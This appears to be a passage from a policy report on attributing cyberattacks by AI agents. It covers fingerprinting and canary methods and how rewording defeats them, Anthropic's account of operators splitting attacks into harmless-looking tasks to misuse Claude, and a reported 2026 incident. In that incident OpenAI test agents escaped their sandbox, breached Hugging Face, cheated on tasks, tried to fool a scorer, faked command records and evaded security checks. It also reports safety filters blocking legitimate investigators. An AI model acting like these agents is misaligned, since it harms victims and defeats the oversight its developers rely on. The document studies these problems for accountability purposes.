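A match is therefore right only about one time in three, even though the test is 99% accurate. With Stemma's measured detection rate of 87.8%, the chance that a match is right falls to 31%.

A second test with the same error rates helps enormously if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. The true source passes both tests 98% of the time, and the expected number of false matches falls to 199 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.02:

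0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.02) ≈ 98%

But if half of the unrelated models that pass the first test also pass the second, about one false match remains, and the chance that a match is right is only about 50%. Two output fingerprints could easily share mistakes, because models trained on similar text may give similar answers. A fingerprint and an account log would make a better pair, because they are less likely to be wrong together. The case against the Syrian air force at Ltamenah was strong for the same reason, since a mistake about the bomb's design would not also have produced evidence of a Su-22 in the air at the right time.

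Other evidence can also shorten the list of candidates before the test. With ten equally likely candidates instead of 200, a single match is right 92% of the time. But investigators need good reasons to remove the other 190, because if the source is among those removed, every match is false.

### Watermarks and agent identifiers

A text watermark is a statistical signal that a developer adds as a model writes. In the most common design, the software divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each new word and favours the green ones. If half the vocabulary is green each time, 200 words of text without the watermark should contain about 100 green words, give or take seven. A count of 140 would be very strong evidence of the watermark, because text without it would reach that count less than once in ten million times.

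However, Chocron and colleagues note that the watermark survives light editing but not a rewrite by another model. Commands also leave less room for a watermark than prose does, because there are fewer ways to write them. Only the developer can decide to add the watermark, and someone running an open-weight model could switch it off. A watermark that survives can at most identify the model but not the account, because every customer's text carries the same signal.

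An agent identifier is a label that an agent presents to the services it visits, such as the name of its model or a registration number. Identifiers are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to fake. Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that ask visiting agents to name their model. When they told agents to give a false name, the answers stopped being useful, but the agents' writing still helped to identify them.

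The combined method accepts a declared name if it passes some basic checks and otherwise relies on behaviour. A plausible false name could therefore override better evidence. That may be tolerable for a company sorting through routine attacks, but in a dispute between states a declared name should only be a lead.

A cryptographically signed identifier would be harder to forge than an unsigned one and could point to an account. But no worldwide rule requires AI agents to carry one, whereas a treaty requires aircraft to carry registration marks. Careful attackers would leave the identifier out or steal someone else's.

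### Matching a victim's records against a company's logs

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent's behaviour to an account. An authorised investigator, such as a police force, places distinctive details, called canaries, where the agent will read them. The hosting company then searches its logs for the canaries.

1. The investigator draws up a list of details that would fit naturally into what the agent reads, secretly picks some at random, and plants them. If the agent answers messages, the investigator can write to it. Otherwise the investigator has to predict where it will go next and plant them there.
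2. The investigator notes when the agent read the material and sends the details to each participating company, along with a narrow time window and the number of details that count as a match.
3. The company searches the inputs of every session in that window. The investigator doesn't see other customers' data.
4. The company ranks the sessions that match. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or give the results to the investigator for further inquiries or legal action.

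The simplest canary is an exact string, such as an invented order number. When the operator did nothing to remove canaries, the search found every reference code planted in a conversation and every random code planted in a hacking exercise. Filtering them out made the attacker's agent less effective. It solved 46% of the hacking challenges without a filter, 27% with a general filter, and 9% with a filter designed to find canaries.

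But an operator who has another model reword everything can destroy an exact string. The protocol therefore also uses canaries based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. Many innocent sessions share any one of these, so the company looks for a combination. Chocron and colleagues planted five per session and measured the following:

| Setting | Canaries needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting |
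|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

In the targeted test, the attacker knew the full list of possible canaries but not which ones the investigator had chosen. Knowing the list was enough to hide most of the marked conversations. An attacker could also drop any input with too many items from the list, but in one test this removed 84% of ordinary conversations.

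The conversations were synthetic, and the false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

False matches matter more at a large company. If 10,000 conversations are active during the time window, a rate of 1.5% produces about 150 false matches in addition to the true one. A stricter rule, requiring six canaries out of nine, lowers the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but misses a fifth of the marked conversations. The resulting list can guide further inquiry but can't support an accusation without other evidence. A random code produces practically no false matches, because no other session should contain it.

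An international investigation would also usually begin after the agent had stopped, too late to plant a canary. But any long string that the agent read can serve as one if no other session in the window contains it. For example, a victim's server might have shown the agent an error message with a unique number. If the victim kept a copy and the company still has its logs, investigators can search the logs for that number as they would for a planted canary.

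The protocol depends on the company being honest, and Chocron and colleagues don't analyze the case where it colludes with the attacker. In a dispute between hostile states, the company may be under orders to find nothing. Investigators could run their own test sessions on its service and check whether its search finds them. The company would lose credibility if it failed this test, but it could pass and still hide the session behind the incident. Even an honestly reported match identifies only an account, which may be stolen or registered under a false name.

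### How copying and imitation weaken the link

Chocron and colleagues also exclude agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, because no outside company has a log to search. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, so identifying the model reveals as little about the attacker as finding chlorine did at Ltamenah.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, usually leaves enough of the original for the better tests to detect. A match therefore shows only that the models share an origin. If an agent's model matches Llama 2, it could be Llama 2 itself or any model derived from it.

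Developers can also train one model on another's outputs, a technique called distillation, so that it inherits some of the other's behaviour. Different fingerprints may then point to different countries. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, distilled one of its models into a version of Llama, which comes from the American company Meta. SELF correctly matched the result to Llama with a distance of 4.8. However, the distilled model's answers might resemble DeepSeek's, and the person running it may have no connection with either company.

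An attacker who wants to frame another country may not need any technical skill, since using that country's most popular model could be enough. Researchers have done little testing of deliberate attempts to imitate a different model, so that risk is harder to assess. The tests of Stemma did not include operators who adapted their models to avoid detection, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using its scores as the sole basis for attribution. Han and colleagues note that independently developed models can also produce similar answers.

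Parameters seem much harder to disguise. The SELF paper describes an attempt to retrain Llama 2 until its fingerprint resembled Qwen's. The model's command of language collapsed, but its fingerprint stayed close to the original.

With some methods, the accuser can also cheat by choosing inputs that make two unrelated models look related. The parties should therefore have a neutral laboratory choose the test questions and the threshold for a match before anyone examines the suspect model.

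### Rerunning the model

If the developer has saved the exact model, investigators can recreate the situation before the incident and see what the model does. They also need its hidden instructions and settings, the documents it consulted, and the responses it received from its tools. Without a saved copy, they can't be sure they are testing the same version. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the field still lacks a reliable way to prove which version a company is running.

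Even an exact copy of the model may behave differently, because language models normally generate each word partly at random. One different word early in a long task can change what an agent does later. Investigators therefore have to rerun the incident many times and report how often the harmful act occurs.

A failure to reproduce the act proves less than it seems to. Suppose the agent behaves well in 100 reruns. If the true rate of harmful behaviour were 3%, that would still happen about one time in 20:

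0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If an agent caused harm in about 3% of runs and customers ran it a million times, it would cause harm about 30,000 times. The developer could still honestly say that it could not reproduce the problem.

A successful rerun shows only that the model can do what the attacker did, and other models may be able to do the same. Investigators should test those models the same way, because a 40% attack rate is weak evidence against one model if the others attack in 38% of runs.

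The agent's environment will also have changed, since the victim will have repaired its network and websites will have new content. Investigators can play back recorded responses instead, but once the agent does something it didn't do the first time, they have no recorded response to give it. The problem is worse when hundreds of agents were exchanging messages, because each agent was part of the others' environment.

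Reruns are more useful for finding a cause than for identifying who was responsible. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical AI financial adviser that begins to recommend a fraudulent product. The cause might be corrupted training data, a false document in its files, a hidden instruction or a software update. The firm using the adviser could remove the suspicious document and rerun the same conversations, while the developer could check the training data. A regulator who sees only the answers could draw only a much less certain conclusion.

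The same approach could help distinguish misuse from failure. Investigators could run the agent many times both with and without the operator's suspicious instruction. If the agent attacked only when given the instruction, that would support a finding of misuse. If it attacked equally often without the instruction, that would support a finding of failure. Laboratories in both countries could each run this test if they first agreed on the settings and the number of runs.

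## From the operator to the responsible developer or state

Identifying the model and the account behind an attack does not settle who is responsible for it. Even if investigators confirm who was using the account, they may not know whom that person was working for. An intelligence officer, a contractor and a criminal could give the same model the same instructions, and the law would treat their governments differently in each case.

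### When a person's act counts as a state's

The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, set out the main rules in its *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law, 2001). The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) treats several as customary law, which binds all states. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution here is a legal conclusion, whereas the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) makes factual findings.

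These articles matter most for AI:

| Article | What counts as the state's conduct | Example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Acts of its organs, such as the army or an intelligence service | A military cyber unit runs the agent |
| 5 | Acts of bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A company with legal powers to police networks uses the agent for that job |
| 7 | Acts of these organs and bodies in their official capacity, even against orders | An officer aims the agent at a hospital that commanders had ruled out |
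| 8 | Acts of people following its instructions, or under its direction or control | A contractor attacks targets that a ministry chose |
| 11 | Acts that it acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government claims a private group's attack as its own operation |

Article 8 will probably cause the most disputes, since governments often use outsiders for operations they intend to deny. The ICJ set a demanding test in 1986, in a case about American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It held the United States responsible for its own support but not for the contras' abuses in general. To establish responsibility for the abuses, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened.

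In 1999 the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in the *Tadić* case. Under this test, a state has "overall control" of an armed group if it goes beyond financing and equipping the group and takes part in planning and supervising its military operations. The International Law Commission (2001) pointed out that the tribunal was judging an individual and had to decide whether the war was international, not whether a state was responsible.

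The ICJ kept to its own test in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacre. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), a state must have given instructions or exercised effective control for each operation in which violations occurred. Belgrade had paid some Bosnian Serb officers' salaries, but that didn't make the officers organs of the state. The court would treat a group as an organ if the group acted in "complete dependence" on the state, and it found that the Bosnian Serb forces had some real autonomy.

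The choice of test changes what investigators must look for. Under overall control, a state could be held responsible for attacks that its ministry never discussed, if investigators can prove that the ministry funded the hacking group and helped plan its campaigns. Under effective control, they need evidence about the specific attack, such as a target list or an approval. AI could make that evidence easier to find, because an agent's transcript may preserve instructions that human hackers would have received by word of mouth.

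Under the articles, a state's responsibility for an agent that exceeds its instructions also depends on who runs the agent. If soldiers run it, Article 7 suggests that the state can't escape responsibility by pointing to its orders. If a contractor runs it, the Commission's commentary on Article 8 says that conduct isn't attributed to the state if it was only incidental to an operation and escaped the state's control. A government could therefore reduce its legal exposure by giving its least predictable agents to contractors. A treaty on AI could remove this incentive by making states responsible for any agent launched on their instructions.

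Adoption under Article 11 requires more than approval, so a state does not adopt a cyberattack merely because its spokesman welcomes it. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, and the ICJ held that this turned the occupation into an act of the state.

### The duty to stop harm from one's territory

A state can also be responsible when nobody knows who carried out an attack. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. The ICJ could not establish who had laid the mines, but in its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. It added that control of territory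 alone does not prove knowledge, but that a victim state that cannot investigate there may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

The rule suits an AI agent running on servers in another country. Once the victim tells the host government about the attack, that government can no longer claim ignorance, so investigators should record exactly when the warning arrived and what it contained. The government would have to try to stop the attack, but would not have to guarantee success. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ described the duty to prevent genocide as a duty to use all reasonably available means, and found that Serbia had breached it even though Serbia had not controlled the killers. That duty came from the Genocide Convention, but a general duty to stop harmful cyber operations would probably work similarly.

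States disagree about whether the territorial duty is binding in cyberspace. A UN group of government experts, which included Americans, Russians and Chinese, listed it among voluntary norms in 2015. France, Germany and the Netherlands regard it as law, while Israel and Britain have expressed doubts.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group the company labelled GTG-1002 had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences,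 and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

The company estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the break-in. People also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. The company counted perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

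Someone who picks a victim and approves a break-in is responsible for it, however much of the work a machine did. If Anthropic's account is right, the incident was misuse, and the difficult question is whom the operators were working for.

In its announcement, Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The full report states the same conclusion as fact, and neither document explains how the company reached it. They contain no registration or payment details, no server addresses and no comparison with earlier Chinese operations. The operators relied mostly on freely available open-source tools, which are weak evidence of nationality. The targets, and signs that the group passed its access on to other teams, suggest an organised intelligence operation but could fit several governments.

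The company may have had good reasons to withhold details, which could teach the operators how to avoid detection. It also contacted victims and the authorities, who may have supplied further evidence. But without the details, readers can't judge how strong the link is.

Security researchers complained that the report lacked technical indicators, such as server addresses and file hashes, which other organisations could have looked for in their own networks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the report was really meant to bring about regulation that would drive out open-source models. Meta published such models, so he had an interest in the matter, and a suspicious motive behind the report would not make its finding false. The missing indicators are the more serious problem, because without them outsiders could not check even that the intrusions had happened.

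Anthropic also corrected its announcement the next day. It had claimed that Claude made thousands of requests per second, when Claude had made thousands in total, often several per second. The mistake doesn't affect the link to China, but Anthropic was using the attack's speed as evidence that a machine had done most of the work.

China's government responded in general terms that it opposes hacking. With no published evidence for the link, it had nothing specific to rebut. Anthropic has also argued publicly for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so Beijing could easily portray the company as an interested party.

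"State-sponsored" is also too vague to establish legal responsibility. It could describe intelligence officers, whose acts count as the state's under Article 4, or contractors working from a ministry's target list, whose acts count under Article 8. It could also describe a group that took government money but chose its own victims. Under the ICJ's test, the state would not be responsible for that group's attacks, so investigators would need to know who chose the 30 targets.

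Even proof that a government ordered an operation might not establish a breach of international law. No general treaty bans peacetime espionage, and states disagree about whether a break-in that only copies data violates the victim state's sovereignty.

### Dividing attribution into three levels

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, set out a framework that divides the attribution of autonomous cyber operations into three separate findings:

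- **Technical attribution:** forensic evidence shows that a system under a state's effective control carried out the operation. Several independent clues must point to the same state.
- **Operational attribution:** an authorisation record identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system.
- **Command attribution:** the commander who authorised it knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent its unlawful use.

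The framework was tested on three cases. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, has strong technical attribution to the United States and Israel, but no public record identifies the unit that authorised it. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread worldwide from Ukraine in 2017, passes the technical test because of evidence in an American indictment. Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure which the United States attributes to China, has weak technical attribution because the attackers used tools already on their victims' systems. None of the three meets the requirements for operational or command attribution.

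The framework requires an authorisation record for operational attribution, which is more than the law requires. Article 4 requires proof that an organ of the state acted, and investigators can obtain that without such a record. The IIT, for example, identified a Syrian air force brigade from the type of aircraft and the base it used, without finding the order. Under the framework, a government could avoid operational attribution by keeping no record of what it authorised.

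Technical attribution has a different weakness: it assumes that the state controlled the attacking system. GTG-1002 used a commercial model that an American company controlled and could cut off. This problem doesn't show up in the test cases, since none clearly involved an AI agent. Malik and colleagues describe Volt Typhoon as AI-driven, but in public accounts of the campaign, people used ordinary administrative tools.

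Command attribution comes from Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. A state can be responsible even if no commander is guilty, and Article 28 applies only to crimes that the court can try, which do not include espionage. Malik and colleagues also acknowledge the difficulty posed by the 2004 *Blaškić* case, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a commander's knowledge of just any risk was not enough for liability. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader, but an agent working at machine speed may still cause harm before its commander has any warning.

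The framework therefore adds no new basis for holding a state responsible. It also leaves out adoption, the duty to stop harm from one's territory, and private developers. It is mainly useful for organising a report, because separate headings show where the evidence runs out. Under those headings, Anthropic would have had to make clear that it had published details of how the operators used Claude but nothing identifying a government unit or commander.

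Malik and colleagues make a more original proposal, that governments should notify a parliamentary committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for an offensive operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. They examined oversight bodies in six democracies and found that only the American intelligence committees could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for some operations. A notice would create a dated record, held outside the executive, that an investigator might later obtain. China has no comparable committee, so the proposal would help least in some of the most contested cases.

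### An agent that nobody told to attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability in a sealed environment and had switched off some safety filters. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, the agents escaped through an unknown flaw in a utility for installing software, and OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

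The case would be simpler under American law if an OpenAI employee had carried out the hack. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in their work, even if it hired and trained them carefully. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff had been negligent. Its best argument would be that OpenAI had weakened the safeguards. Weil doubts that this was clearly unreasonable, because testing a less restricted model has benefits.

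A prosecution would be harder still. The main American hacking statute covers people who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that Congress may need to act because hacking law is based on human intent. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Ryan Calo argues that a criminal case would probably fail unless the company had been at least reckless. In Britain and the EU, the victim has the same duty to report a data breach as before, but according to Mondaq, it is unclear who is responsible for what the agent did.

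Lawyers disagree about whether a civil court should require proof that the developer was negligent. Some, including Weil, favour strict liability, under which the developer pays for the damage even if it took reasonable care, much as the keeper of a wild animal does. Calo expects negligence to become easier to prove, because developers can no longer claim that nobody could have foreseen such an attack.

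Weil also considers treating the agent like an employee. The company would then be liable if the agent broke the law to complete its task, but probably not if it pursued a goal of its own. Companies would therefore have a reason to argue that their agents had done the latter, and investigators would have to determine what goal the agent was pursuing. Under strict liability, investigators would need to establish only whose agent it was and what damage it caused.

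OpenAI was both developer and operator, but a customer will often be running the agent. The developer can then blame the customer for giving the agent too many permissions, while the customer blames the model's training. Investigators would need records from both companies. With an open-weight model, the developer has no control over what happens after release, so the operator may be the only realistic defendant.

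These are domestic rules, and a judgment from one state's courts is hard to enforce in a hostile state. International law doesn't solve this problem, because a company's conduct is not attributed to its home state merely because of its nationality. If the victim in July had been a Chinese company, China could have invoked only the United States' duty to stop harm from its territory. American officials could hardly have stopped an attack that OpenAI itself had not noticed. China's argument would have been stronger if a government had tested the model beforehand and seen it break out.

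If a state's own military runs the agent, responsibility is easier to establish. A companion paper, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026), argues that Article 4 applies whether a person or a machine carried out the individual act. The state could try to plead force majeure, meaning an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control. But Article 23 rules out that defence if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. A better defence might be that the obligation forbids only deliberate acts.

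Nayak and colleagues also propose treaty language. A state would answer for harm that an autonomous system causes within the limits of its authorisation, unless the state can show two things. One is that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. The other is that human control of the system exceeded a threshold when the state deployed it. They score human control from 0 to 1, based on how well the state understands the system, can predict it, stop it, intervene in time and audit it afterwards. The threshold depends on π, the probability that the most civilian-like target is civilian:

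Threshold = 0.7π + 0.28

For a wholly civilian target, such as a hospital, π is 1 and the threshold is 0.98. Eleven past cyber operations scored between 0.19 and 0.66, and even an imaginary well-governed system scored only 0.91. If π is 0.85, the threshold falls to 0.875 and the imaginary system passes. But three AI raters that scored it independently gave it only 0.80 to 0.82, which is below the threshold. A state's liability shouldn't depend on a score that varies this much between raters and uses weights that Nayak and colleagues describe as illustrative.

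The proposed defence might also weaken existing law. Article 7 holds a state responsible when its officers exceed their orders, yet the treaty could excuse a state whose weapon exceeded its limits. Drafters would do better to keep the rule on responsibility and leave out the exception.

### How states accuse one another

Governments have usually published more evidence about cyberattacks than Anthropic did about GTG-1002, though often not about the link to a state. In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies blamed Russia's military for NotPetya in short statements with almost no evidence. Moscow called the accusation groundless and part of a campaign against Russia.

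The American indictment of October 2020 was much more detailed. It charged six Russian military intelligence officers. According to Malik and colleagues' summary, it cited the password-stealing tool Mimikatz, code from earlier attacks by the same group, and infrastructure that overlapped with a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. Mimikatz is weak evidence on its own because anyone can download it, but the reused code and infrastructure are better evidence. No court has tested the charges, since Russia does not extradite its citizens.

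In February 2024, American agencies and their partners published a long technical advisory to help companies find the Volt Typhoon intruders, but wrote far less about why they held the Chinese government responsible. China's national computer virus centre replied with reports claiming that the culprits were ransomware criminals and that American agencies had invented the link to Beijing. The advisory could not settle that dispute because its technical detail mostly described the intruders' methods.

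A joint announcement can also hide differences between the accusers. In July 2021 the United States, Britain, the EU and others criticised China on the same day over attacks through Microsoft's Exchange email software. Britain blamed Chinese state-backed actors. The EU, more cautiously, said the attacks had come from Chinese territory and urged Beijing not to let its territory be used this way. China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as fabricated and demanded complete evidence. Additional signatories add little weight if they all rely on the same intelligence, and outsiders usually can't tell whether they do.

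Accused governments would probably deny responsibility whatever the evidence, but some of their objections have substance. UN experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate such accusations, but Britain maintains that international law does not oblige a state to publish its evidence. Attackers also plant false clues. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea made their program look North Korean, and the United States later charged Russian officers with the attack. The accusers are usually rivals of the accused state, and they collect the evidence, judge it and choose the response themselves.

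An international body would only partly answer that last objection, as the OPCW's experience with Russia shows. But it could avoid the ambiguity of July 2021 by stating whether it accused a state of carrying out the attack through its own officers, directing someone else to do it, or knowingly letting it continue.

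## Who has investigated AI incidents so far, and on whose terms

Governments that accuse one another of cyberattacks usually collect the evidence themselves. But after the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI, whose agents had done the damage, held most of the evidence. It also decided which outsiders could study the agents, on which questions and for how long, and those outsiders learned a great deal about the agents but much less about the company.

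### How the two companies connected their findings

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for AI developers. The main break-in began on 11 July 2026, and the company had locked the intruders out by 13 July. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, had flagged several signals that together indicated an intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had run the whole attack. The company hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement.

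Its analysts first tried to study the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The analysts then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which kept the evidence in-house. The model helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind the attack. It wrongly suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. The agents belonged to a developer testing its own models, and most of them ran on an unreleased research model that no outsider would have considered.

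OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence that led to the answer:

- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. They saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own attack. Its investigators had also come across an OpenAI server name and the same outside account.
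- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible.

Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled. The credentials, the server name and the account all matched, which makes the link very hard to doubt. Hugging Face might have discovered OpenAI's role on its own, since it already had the server name. But that name could also have meant that a stranger had hijacked OpenAI's server, and only OpenAI could rule this out quickly.

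OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

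Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warnings before the breach. OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response. The admission is credible because it hurts the company, but OpenAI chose which warnings to disclose.

### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. On 29 July the parties agreed on seven questions:

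1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question and limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of the company's own investigation and how the behaviour arose in training.

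Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers. They could request data but could not search the company's systems. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They took no fee but used about $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

Their best idea was a test of whether OpenAI had given them everything. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each recorded the actions and reasoning of one agent. The investigators also had a copy of the message board, so they could check one record against the other:

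1. They took 100 messages at random from the board.
2. They found that 15 of these concerned the attack on Hugging Face.
3. They searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, and found only three.

OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators had already written in their draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI invited them back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which it chose by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and believed they had identified which agents wrote six more.

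Any investigator who depends on a suspect's files could use this method. Because OpenAI supplied both records, though, the test would catch a careless selection but not records deliberately cut to match. A record from another source would be a stronger check. Skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had one, quoting the company as recovering about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs on a code sandbox.

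The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had worked out a way to cheat on any task. They then spent days looking for a way to fool an automated scorer that they thought would check how they had got their answers, but OpenAI wasn't using one. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they rarely held back, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a person.

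The agents had also interfered with the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked records of commands, although all the fakes that the investigators found were small experiments. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board significantly but can't rule it out. The OPCW had to ask who had handled a gas cylinder before it arrived, but investigators of AI agents must also check whether the agents themselves changed the records of what they did.

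There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they noticed only later, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had deliberately disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR acknowledges that the model could have lied to them without their noticing. A model from an unrelated developer could have reread a sample of the transcripts, if OpenAI's confidentiality rules allowed it.

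### Where the accounts differ

Nobody disputes whose agents broke into Hugging Face, and the accounts differ mainly over why. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the models were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since they could already produce the answers. METR's explanation has better support because it draws on the written reasoning of some 1,300 agents, whereas OpenAI announced its explanation a day after discovering the link. With 700 agents involved, both aims were probably present. But an agent trying to defeat a check for cheating is more worrying than one looking for answers, because it is trying to deceive whoever relies on the check.

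Descriptions of the agents' intentions also vary. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026) reports that a UN panel later called the conduct malicious because the agents had identified it as unauthorised in their own reasoning. These claims are compatible, since an agent can knowingly break a rule without wanting to damage anything.

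METR found that agents often tried to evade the scorer and automated security checks, but found only rare and weak signs that they were hiding from people. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, however, cites the METR report for the claim that the agents hid their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers.

The two main reports came out on the same day, 26 August, and METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand. METR says an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI says an agent found 14. They may have counted the same discovery differently. The number hardly matters here, but an accused government would seize on a discrepancy like this, so investigators should reconcile such details before publishing.

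The biggest gap is that no outsider has published a check of the role training may have played. OpenAI reports that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It also trained agents on this model during the weeks when the improvised message board and unintended internet access were available. Training may therefore have rewarded the behaviour that later led to the attack, which would make the company's own choices a larger part of the cause. METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and to test whether a developer's planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

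### What the UN panel added

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts assess evidence for governments, and the panel describes its mandate as scientific and non-political (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel chose the Hugging Face breach for its first thematic brief. It published the brief on 21 September, before final editing, as world leaders gathered in New York.

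The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel also warned that a local failure could spread across borders. Common Dreams quotes the brief's finding that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response had all failed at once.

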